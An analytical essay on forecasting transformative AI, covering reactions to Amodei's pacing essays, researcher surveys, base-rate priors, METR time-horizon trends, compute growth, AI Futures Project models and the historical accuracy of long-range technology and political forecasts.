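The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz agrees that carelessness makes the risks much worse and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. He doubts that good practice and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence. He also thinks a company that races to the front to set an example encourages others to race.

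The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares developers to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He first took Amodei to be proposing 50 km/h, when the sensible thing would be to stop the car. After the second essay, he revised this to 85 km/h. Amodei might answer that other cars are on the same road and that some of their drivers would not stop. That is a reason to seek an agreement among the drivers, as Amodei does, but it doesn't make driving on any safer.

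Anthropic has taken some steps on its own. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will also wait 14 days before using the model for research on making AI more capable. Over the six further generations of models that Häggström imagines, these waits would total 84 days.

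The company also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to improve security and alignment, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in September he had written that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, and six weeks is about 6 to 12 percent of that time.

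## The view that transformative AI can be forecast in probabilities

Anthropic told investors that it had met its research threshold partly because of what it expected from models that did not exist yet. Forecasters think people can state such expectations as probabilities, even over much longer periods. They accept that nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, but they think people still have some basis for estimating when it will. Hardly anyone thinks AGI is as likely to arrive next Tuesday as sometime in the next twenty years. Anyone who agrees can then ask how much more likely it is to arrive in the longer period.

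A forecast is usually a probability distribution, which gives the chance that the technology will have arrived by each future year. News reports tend to quote only the median, the year by which the probability reaches 50 percent. People who have to prepare may care more about the chance of an early arrival, just as homeowners insure against a fire even though one is unlikely to happen soon.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its surveys of AI researchers, Katja Grace argues that there is no alternative to guessing, because a government that chooses between speeding a technology up and regulating it is already guessing at the size of the benefits and harms. She adds that the stated guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is deciding, though she sees little reason to think the researchers' forecasts are highly reliable. Deutsch could agree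 that everyone has to guess and still deny that a number improves the guess, and whether it does depends on where the number comes from.

### Asking AI researchers

The simplest method is to ask people who work on AI. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a 2012–2013 survey about machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 50 percent chance of such machines by some time between 2040 and 2050, and a 90 percent chance by 2075.

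The research group AI Impacts has run a larger survey four times, in 2016 and every year from 2022 to 2024. For the 2023 round, published by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), it contacted about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that it would not especially attract people worried about the risks. AI Impacts also offered payment and sent many reminders. About 15 percent of those contacted took part. Each question went to a random subset of them, which let AI Impacts ask the same thing in several ways.

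In the journal version of the results, Korzekwa and his co-authors report a 10 percent chance that unaided machines will outperform people at every possible task by 2027, and a 50 percent chance by 2047. In the 2022 survey, the 50 percent date was 2060. Müller and Bostrom had obtained a date similar to 2047 for a much easier target, so researchers' expectations had probably changed more in ten years than a comparison of the dates would show.

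Other respondents, asked about the full automation of labour, gave it a 10 percent chance by 2037 and a 50 percent chance by 2116. The 69-year gap between 2116 and the 2047 milestone is hard to defend. AI Impacts defines that milestone as AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation as the point when machines could be built to do the same for any occupation. Because occupations consist of tasks, full automation should come no later than the 2047 milestone.

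Sarma and colleagues attribute some of the difference to deployment, because full automation requires businesses to adopt the machines. But the definition requires only that such machines could exist. The two groups of respondents probably didn't differ much either, because the questions were assigned at random. Perhaps someone who reads "every occupation" pictures nurses and judges, while someone who reads "every task" pictures problems on a screen. Whatever the reason, many of the answers cannot reflect settled beliefs about a date.

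Smaller changes in wording also affect the estimates. Some respondents name the year by which a milestone will have a given probability, and others give the probability that it will happen by a given year. According to Sarma and colleagues, changes in framing can shift the estimate for a milestone by ten to fifteen years. AI Impacts keeps all the versions and reports the differences, which is the honest way to handle the problem but does not show which version is closest to what people believe.

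Tom Adamczewski's *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, published by AI Impacts in December 2024, reanalyses the 2023 survey answers. Adamczewski pooled the questions about tasks and occupations and reported a range instead of a single date, with a 20 percent chance by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. He thought it was clearly right to show the spread of responses, but was much less sure how to combine them. He had very low confidence that taking the median was an improvement, although this choice has a large effect on the numbers. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024, but at the end of October 2025 it still described the results as coming soon.

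The main weakness of these surveys is that the respondents may not be good at forecasting. Someone can know a great deal about training neural networks without being any good at estimating what will happen in 2047. The published answers are also more than three years old, which is a long time in AI.

### Starting from how long people have tried

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote a report on what people could conclude about AI before looking at any details. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky describes the thought experiment behind it. Someone goes into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and receives a yearly message with only how much money and time people have spent on AI and whether they have succeeded. The question is what she should expect by 2021.

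Her position is like that of a person who knows nothing about astronomy except that the sun has risen every day so far. Filan used the same kind of reasoning to estimate how long present ways of building AI would last. For AGI, the forecaster begins with a chance of success in the first year, written as 1/N, and lowers it a little after each failure. After n years without success, the chance of success within the next m years is

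1 − (N + n − 1)/(N + n + m − 1).

Suppose the chance of success in the first year was 1/300 and researchers have failed for 70 years. The chance for the next year is then 1/370, for the year after that 1/371, and so on. The chance of success within ten years is 1 − 369/379, or about 2.6 percent.

The forecast depends heavily on the first-year chance, which a forecaster might base on a reference class, meaning a group of comparable cases such as other ambitious research programmes. A first-year chance of 1/100 gives a 5.6 percent chance over the next ten years, and 1/1,000 gives 0.9 percent. Laplace's original rule, which amounts to a first-year chance of 1/2, gives 12 percent.

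The chance also depends on whether she counts years or research effort. If the next ten years will include as much research as the previous seventy did, she might count them as seventy years, which raises the chance from 2.6 to about 16 percent. Davidson considered researchers' time and computing power as well as calendar years. His best guesses were 8 percent by 2036 (with a range of 1 to 18 percent), 13 percent by 2060 and 20 percent by 2100.

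Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, used this result to argue about the burden of proof. Many people think the idea of transformative AI this century is too wild to accept without overwhelming evidence. He suggests that this reaction usually depends on a simple comparison that makes the event look improbable. For example, a person may point out that researchers have tried for decades without success.

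The formula supports Karnofsky on this point. If the first-year chance of success is 1/300, the chance of success within the next ten years starts at 3.2 percent and falls to 2.6 percent after seventy years of failure. A few decades of failure lower the estimate only slightly if nobody knew at the start whether the job would take fifty years or five thousand.

Karnofsky also gave a 15 to 30 percent chance that this is the most important century in history, in one sense or another. That is harder to defend, because if humanity has between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries in all, a randomly chosen one has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most important. Karnofsky replies that this century is far from random. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and people built the first general-purpose electronic computers less than a hundred years ago.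 He accepts that even after his adjustments, the starting probability is about a hundred times lower than his own estimate, so the evidence about AI has to make up the difference.

The amount of evidence needed depends on the starting figure. To reach an even chance, someone who starts at 2.6 percent needs evidence that is about 37 times more likely if AGI is within ten years of arriving than if it isn't. Someone who starts at 1 in 1,000 needs evidence that is 999 times more likely. AI doing a growing share of AI research might well provide a factor of 37, but a factor of 999 would be hard for any single kind of evidence to provide.

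People can choose the reference class to suit the answer they want, which weakens the method. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for about two centuries, which makes explosive growth look unlikely. But over thousands of years growth has mostly accelerated, and Karnofsky also describes a projection of that longer pattern in which explosive growth occurs between 2043 and 2065.

Davidson's woman in isolation also lacks nearly all the relevant evidence. She is like someone guessing when a marathon runner will finish, knowing only that the runner is still on the course. That was a reasonable place to start in 2021, but forecasters who can see how far AI has progressed should use that evidence too.

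### Extending the trends

Trend extrapolation uses this information. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, devised a measure in 2025 called the time horizon. Its researchers collect tasks, mostly in software, and measure how long skilled people take to do them. They then set an AI agent to work on the same tasks and fit a curve to its successes and failures. A simple version of the curve gives the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t as

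p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where h is the 50 percent time horizon and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and b is 1, the agent will succeed half the time on four-hour tasks, 80 percent of the time on one-hour tasks, and 20 percent of the time on sixteen-hour tasks. The hours are a measure of difficulty for people, and the agent itself may need only a few minutes.

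From 2019 to 2025, the 50 percent horizon doubled about every seven months, and METR put it at nearly five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the doubling time during 2025 at about 3.5 months. The two rates lead to very different forecasts. At the slower rate, a five-hour horizon would grow to one 40-hour working week in 21 months and to one working year, about 2,000 hours, in five years. At the faster rate, those increases would take less than 11 months and two and a half years.

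The horizon is shorter when the work must be reliable. At 80 percent success, the best horizon was only 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The kind of task matters even more. Redwood Research reports that AI agents with modest supporting software have completed some tasks that would take people months or years, when the results were easy to check. An agent rewriting a program can compare the old and new versions by running them, while an agent advising a government on pensions would have to wait decades for a comparable check.

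Other researchers have looked beyond software. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues had experienced workers make over 60,000 evaluations of AI's work on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from ordinary jobs. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the models succeeded roughly 60 percent of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70 percent by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, they will succeed on most text-based tasks 88 to 97 percent of the time by 2030.

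It makes more sense to extend the odds, the ratio of successes to failures, than the success rates themselves, because a straight line through those two rates would pass 100 percent in 2029. The odds rose from 1.5 to about 2.3 in five quarters. If they keep growing at that rate, the success rate will be a little above 90 percent at the start of 2030, in line with the published range.

Mertens and colleagues also found a longer horizon than METR's trend implies. A 60 percent success rate on 90-minute tasks in the second quarter of 2024 means the models' 50 percent horizon on such work was longer than 90 minutes. Tracing METR's five hours back at a doubling every seven months gives about 50 minutes for the same period. The workers judged whether text was minimally sufficient, which may be a lower standard than a working program has to meet. A forecast that AI will soon do "a week's work" is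 therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies the work and how good it has to be.

Forecasters also extrapolate the growth in AI's inputs. Genewein and colleagues estimate yearly gains from hardware, investment and algorithms that multiply to 11.25, which they round down to tenfold yearly growth in effective compute. Over ten years, the rounding alone lowers the projection by a factor of more than three.

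The real uncertainty is larger. Genewein and colleagues cite another estimate in which algorithms improve sixfold a year instead of threefold, which would bring the yearly growth to 22.5. The effect of compounding at different rates is as follows:

| Growth per year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | about 3,000 times | about 10 million times (10⁷) |
| 10 times | 100,000 times | 10 billion times (10¹⁰) |
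| 20 times | 3.2 million times | about 10 trillion times (10¹³) |

Growth rates of fivefold and twentyfold a year differ by a factor of four, but after ten years the results differ by a factor of about a million. A forecaster who is unsure which rate is right can still say something useful about 2028, but not much about 2036.

At least one of the three trends, the growth in spending, cannot last ten years. Sarma and colleagues put the AI infrastructure spending of the largest technology companies at more than $300 billion a year. If that grew 2.5 times a year for ten years, it would reach nearly $3 quadrillion, more than twenty times the world's current annual output. If spending stopped growing after five years while hardware and algorithms kept improving at the same rates, the combined growth over ten years would be about 200 million times instead of 10 billion.

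These ranges are much narrower when expressed as a model's error in predicting text. Researchers have found scaling laws, under which this error falls by a fixed percentage each time computing power doubles. Suppose that error is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is effective compute, so that each doubling cuts the error by about 3.4 percent. Growth of 10 million times would leave 45 percent of today's error, and growth of 10 trillion times would leave 22 percent, so a millionfold disagreement about compute amounts to a twofold disagreement about error. Nobody knows, however, what a model with 22 percent of today's error could do that one with 45 percent could not.

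Test scores are an imperfect guide to that. Developers may train for a test, and its questions may leak into the training data. Sarma and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options 57 percent of the time on a widely used multiple-choice exam, which suggests it may have seen some of the questions before. Even accurate measurements of a trend cannot show when it will end.

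### Models of how AI gets built

A structural model is meant to represent what produces the trend. The best-known early example is the biological anchors model that Ajeya Cotra developed for Open Philanthropy in 2020. Cotra estimated how much computing power the human brain uses, worked out how much might be needed to train an AI of comparable ability, and projected when a developer could afford it. The median date for transformative AI was around 2050, with a substantial chance that it would arrive in the 2030s or 2040s.

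Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude, but this matters less the faster effective compute grows. If effective compute doubles each year, a thousandfold higher estimate of what is needed makes the forecast date for AGI ten years later. If it grows tenfold each year, the difference is only three years. Growth has been faster than Cotra assumed, and according to Sarma and colleagues, such models, reworked with newer data, give central dates around 2030. The models' more basic assumption, that an AI with as much computing power as a brain could do what a brain does, remains unproved.

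Davidson later extended this approach with a model in which AI speeds up AI research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, uses a model with a similar feedback loop. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the group's model originally predicted when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They used METR's time horizon to estimate how much effective compute this would take.

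They found two problems with this. Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree about whether the horizon grows exponentially or faster. Suppose a five-hour horizon first doubles in seven months. If every later doubling also takes seven months, the horizon will reach about 5,000 hours after 70 months. If each doubling instead takes 10 percent less time than the one before, the horizon will become infinite after the same 70 months. The difference is very hard to see early on, since the first three doublings take 21 months in one case and 19 in the other.

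In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues therefore added ways of setting the threshold from AI companies' revenue and from coding uplift, which measures how much AI speeds up a company's engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1. For example, if engineers now work 1.5 times as fast with AI and the excess over 1 doubles every six months, they will work five times as fast after 18 months. Lifland and colleagues prefer the uplift method, which avoids the puzzle about infinite horizons, but someone still has to decide what uplift an automated coder would provide. In this example, choosing 17 instead of 5 would make the forecast date a year later.

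In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their dates hardly changed in August. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, so a year now brought about as much progress as 20 months once had.

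Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given this less than a 4 percent chance. All the forecasters now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. This is an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

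To get dates for the superhuman researcher, they used several methods:

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Linear growth in "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Exponential growth in the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | late 2027 |
| Growth in the speed-up gained from each improvement in a general capability score | July or December 2027 |
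| The existing model, keeping only simulated futures with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Several of these methods depend on reports about one company's recent progress, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. METR said it would not be surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic employees may also overestimate how much AI helps them.

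The February date deserves particular caution. When something happens that had a very low probability under a model, a forecaster can keep only the simulations in which it happened, or she can trust the model less. Suppose she was 90 percent confident in the original model, under which the speed-up had a 4 percent chance, and gave the other 10 percent to a model under which it had a 30 percent chance. After seeing the speed-up, she should be only about 55 percent confident in the original. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but reached no strong conclusions. The unexpected speed is still a good reason to think that powerful AI is nearer than it seemed in August, but it is a weaker reason to believe a particular month.

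### Writing out one possible future

Many of the same forecasters are better known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario that describes month by month how a fictional company called OpenBrain might build superhuman AI. They wrote it one period at a time, beginning with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. Then they discarded that draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people.

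AI 2027 has two endings. The second, written after the first was finished, is more hopeful and starts from roughly the same premises. AI 2027 says that its scenario is not a recommendation and that it aims for predictive accuracy. It also calls the task impossible, comparing it to predicting how a Third World War in 2027 would go. It argues that trying is still useful because a complete picture exposes connections a forecaster might otherwise miss, and because definite claims let people check later who was right.

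Many readers took the title to mean that the forecasters expected AGI in 2027. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their mode, or single most likely year, when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later. The median is often later than the mode in AI forecasts because AGI can arrive only a few years before the most likely year but could arrive many decades after it. Suppose someone gives AGI a 5 percent chance of arriving in 2026, and 18, 14, 11 and 8 percent chances for the next four years, with the rest spread thinly over later decades. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2030, and AGI has an 82 percent chance of arriving in a year other than 2027.

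A scenario has to pick one path, so a mode is a natural choice, but a reader who remembers only the title will come away with a much more confident forecast than the forecasters made. The story form makes this worse because each added detail makes the story more vivid but, as with Yudkowsky and Soares's Sable, less likely to happen as written. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a figure later revised to nearer 75 percent.

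In 2026 the group published *AI 2040: Plan A*. In their November update, Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and referred readers to *AI 2040* for the agreement. *AI 2040* is a plan, so the year in its title is not a revised forecast of when AGI will arrive.

### Which signals are robust

Sarma and colleagues rated the main signals for robustness, by which they meant how consistent and independent a signal is, not how accurately it predicts a date.

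| Signal | Rating | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | High | More computing power does not guarantee more capability |
| Capital investment | High | Investors can be wrong, and bubbles happen |
| Movement of forecasts towards earlier dates | High | Definitions differ and the forecasters are not a representative group |
| Continuation of scaling laws | Medium | The laws may fail for new methods or larger systems |
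| Predictions of a particular date | Low | Nobody has a track record, and small changes in assumptions matter a great deal |
| Forecasts of economic effects | Low | Experts disagree about how AI will spread through the economy |

The high rating for computing power seems right, since companies can count chips and power stations. The rating for investment is more doubtful. Sarma and colleagues point out that the companies spending the most are often the ones predicting AGI soonest, so the spending and the predictions are not independent. A company may also spend heavily because it fears its rivals, even if it doubts AGI is near.

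On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the median date for AGI, by a fairly undemanding definition, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Despite this trend, a consistent forecaster cannot expect her own probability to move in a particular direction. If she gives AGI a 40 percent chance by 2033 and is sure that she will say 60 percent next year, she should say 60 percent now. In practice, forecasts have moved both ways. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023 − 2026* shows forecasters moving towards later dates in 2025 and back towards earlier ones in 2026. According to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), most forecasters had expected too little progress over the previous 18 months.

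All three highly rated signals concern how soon powerful AI will arrive. Forecasts about the economy are the most relevant to what happens afterwards, but they have a low rating and mostly cover output and jobs over a few decades.

In a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, the median AI researcher gave at least a 5 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. The median was the same among respondents who had thought little about the subject, so the figure doesn't depend on people who already had strong fears about AI. But people who have no idea and want to give a small number might also answer 5 percent.

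Karnofsky thought there was about a two-thirds chance of transformative AI by 2100. If it came, he gave at least a 50 percent chance that people as we know them would soon stop being the main force in world events. If that happened, he gave at least a 50 percent chance that whatever replaced them could create a stable civilisation across the galaxy. Multiplying these gives a chance of at least about 17 percent that all three would happen. Surveys, priors, trends and models of AI research help estimate the first probability, but help very little with the other two.

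*AI 2027* illustrates the same limitation. Its two endings share one history until the people in charge decide whether to slow down. Superhuman AI arrives at about the same time in both, but one ending is far better for humanity than the other.

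## How accurate long-range and AI forecasts have been

Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions about the next six months, while forecasts of transformative AI often look decades ahead. People who rely on the longer forecasts assume that some forecasting skill remains over that span. Researchers have tested this by checking old forecasts of technology and politics and, more recently, by scoring predictions about AI. They found that accuracy depends on the subject of a forecast as well as on how far ahead it looks.

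### Predictions for 2000 and 2020

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed one hundred technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports how eight experts rated each prediction on a five-point scale. The panel judged about 45 percent of the predictions accurate. The business use of computers and satellite broadcasts straight into people's homes got some of the best ratings, while human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives got some of the worst.

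Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected a much better result. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, notes that they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would have bet at odds between 5 to 1 against and 5 to 1 on. So they must have given each of the first hundred more than an 83 percent chance. If they gave every item 90 percent and 45 percent came true, their Brier score was 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81, or about 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 from giving every item 50 percent. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, but it is hard to read the list as anything other than predictions.

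About 80 percent of their predictions about computers and communication were right, against fewer than half in the other fields. Albright's explanation is that computers were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable by 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to extend that they didn't have for hibernation.

Kott and Perconti obtained a higher figure in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018). They collected forecasts, mostly for 2020, from five sources of the 1990s, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and an adventure novel by a US Army intelligence officer. They turned these into 81 short statements, such as one that a robotic ground vehicle would serve as a scout. Ten senior Army scientists each judged the statements within their own expertise and could give partial credit. A statement counted as true if someone in any country had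 built and tested a working system, put it on sale or brought it into use.

The average accuracy was 0.76. It was 0.87 for technologies that gather or process information and 0.65 for those with physical effects, such as guns, armour and vehicles. Kott and Perconti concluded that the long-term future of technology "is not unknowable".

Their method favors the forecasters in several ways. They dropped statements too vague to judge, and they removed caveats, so nobody can tell whether a forecaster was 55 or 95 percent sure. Some statements also contradict each other. One source predicted an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft and another predicted that no ground or air platform would have one, so the list was likely to be right about one of them. The most serious problem, as Kott and Perconti acknowledge, is that they did not count the technologies forecasters failed to predict. If someone had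 described the battlefield of 2020 without mentioning an important new weapon, the omission would not have lowered their score.

The choice of test also makes a large difference. Kott and Perconti mention an earlier study by Fye and colleagues in which only 14 percent of forecasts for more than ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 38 or 39 percent of shorter ones. Fye and colleagues required the technology to arrive within 30 percent of the forecast's length from the predicted year, so a technology predicted for 20 years ahead had to arrive between 14 and 26 years after the forecast. One that arrived after five years would fail this test but pass Kott and Perconti's, which required only that it exist by the deadline. AI timelines are forecasts of when something will happen, so the stricter test is the relevant one.

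A much older study is more directly relevant to where AI leads. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions Americans made in that period with what had happened since. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true, and experts in a technology were no better at predicting it than other people. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than those about the technology itself. For example, someone in 1900 might well have expected cheap cars without expecting suburbs and shopping centres.

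### Why old forecasts are hard to learn from

Muehlhauser wanted to know how far Open Philanthropy, where he worked, could rely on forecasts of ten years or more. He found only a few large, systematic checks of such forecasts, and then commissioned Mullins to check at least 400 more forecasts (*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, 2018). In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he reported that he had learned very little from any of these checks.

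Many old forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964, forecasters predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, which might include a chess computer or a program that can only pass an IQ test. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is much easier to check. But even precise forecasts can be hard to score. A 1967 forecast predicted the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, and Mullins found two sources that disagreed substantially about the actual number.

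Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, so nobody can check their calibration. Their forecasts usually lack a baseline, such as a poll of educated people at the time, to show how difficult the questions were. A person can build an excellent record by making easy predictions, such as that the world's population will be larger in ten years.

Muehlhauser added that the forecasters often had little reason to try hard, since nobody planned to check their work. Even where one method did better than another, the studies could rarely show why. He also doubted that old exercises could be compared with his own forecasts, because his colleagues had training in calibration and knew about earlier research on forecasting. These faults make a success rate of 45 or 76 percent a poor guide to how far to trust a new forecast, but they do not show that long-range forecasting fails.

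### Cost trends

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, avoided several of these problems by testing a simple rule instead of people. They took yearly cost data for 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. For many past dates, they calculated the average change in cost over the previous five years and assumed that it would continue. This gave them 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, all of which they could check.

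They treat progress as a random walk with a steady drift. If y is the logarithm of a technology's cost, then

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ,

where μ is the average yearly change and nₜ is a random shock with standard deviation K. In the simplest version, a forecast τ years ahead that uses m years of past changes has an expected squared error of

K² (τ + τ²/m).

The first term comes from new shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from misjudging the trend at the start, and it grows faster because a wrong slope takes the forecast further off course every year.

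Suppose a technology's cost has been falling by about 10 percent a year and K is 0.1. With five years of data, a one-year forecast will typically be off by about 11 percent, and a 20-year forecast by a factor of 2.7. The forecaster would expect the cost after 20 years to be about 14 percent of its present level, but anything from 5 to 37 percent would be unsurprising. She can be fairly sure that the technology will get much cheaper, but not by how much. The forecast errors that Farmer and Lafond found in real data grew with the horizon much as their model predicted, once they allowed for similar shocks in neighbouring years.

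This is good evidence that some long trends are predictable, and that forecasters can estimate roughly how large their errors will be. But Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster in the 1950s could not have known to leave it out. For several decades, expert forecasts of its cost in the United States were about a third of the actual cost.

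Technologies that improved faster were also more erratic. In the sample, K was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. DNA sequencing improved fastest, its cost falling by a factor of about 2.3 a year. According to Genewein and colleagues, the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls by at least a factor of four a year. If the pattern holds at that faster rate, which nobody has tested, a five-year forecast of this cost from five years of data would typically be off by a factor of about 30. The direction would still be clear, because the predicted fall would be about 1,000-fold.

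### Political forecasts over 25 years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research identified the superforecasters, also asked people who study world politics to forecast much further ahead. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results after the 25-year forecasts came due. In 1988, 13 forecasters estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 forecasters answered similar questions and also judged the likelihood of 40 border changes and secessions. Each group included both specialists in the subject and well-informed generalists.

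Tetlock and colleagues compared the forecasters' Brier scores (lower is better) with those of two simple rules. One always predicted no change. The other gave every country the same probability of change, equal to how often change actually happened over that period, which nobody could have known when the forecasts were made.

| Subject and horizon | Specialists | Generalists | True frequency | No change |
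|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

The nuclear specialists' forecasts still showed skill after 25 years. On average, they had given the countries that became declared nuclear powers a 72 percent chance of doing so, and those that did not a 9 percent chance. The generalists had given 52 and 13 percent. On borders, specialists did no better than generalists, and accuracy fell about two and a half times as fast as on nuclear weapons. Experts can therefore forecast some political questions 25 years ahead, but not political questions in general.

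The nuclear result depends on only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, which account for every case of change. Pakistan and North Korea counted twice because both groups had judged them. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. They attribute whatever predictability they found to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history", which does not describe AI.

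### Early predictions of human-level AI

People have made confident forecasts about AI since the 1950s. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined 257 predictions, 95 of which implied a date for human-level AI. The most common prediction was that it was 15 to 25 years away. They found no evidence for the joke that people always expect AI to arrive just before their own deaths.

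Armstrong and Sotala's best-known result was that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, but this came from a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the data did not show who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column for whether a prediction relied on expert authority, which put Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good on both sides of the comparison. They accepted the correction. Armstrong then regrouped the data and found that 54 percent of predictions by AGI researchers fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 percent for other AI researchers and 13 percent for people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists. Half of the predictions in this last group were for more than 75 years ahead.

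So the groups did differ, perhaps because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it. The habit of predicting AGI in "about twenty years" is still a reason to distrust such forecasts. Someone who made that prediction every year from 1960 would have been wrong for decades. If AGI arrives in 2030, her 2010 prediction will have been right, but that would not show that she knew more in 2010 than in 1970.

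### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

More recent forecasters gave probabilities for specific events, which makes them much easier to score. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, of which Tetlock is president, brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Over four months they answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to change one another's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives these probabilities for what AI went on to achieve:

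| Outcome | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. On the four questions, the experts' probabilities were between 2.2 and 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters'. How much this should raise someone's trust in the experts depends on whether the four results were independent. If they were, the ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But the same improvements in language models lie behind all four, so it is safer to treat them as closer to one result, which favours the experts by only about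 2.5 to 1.

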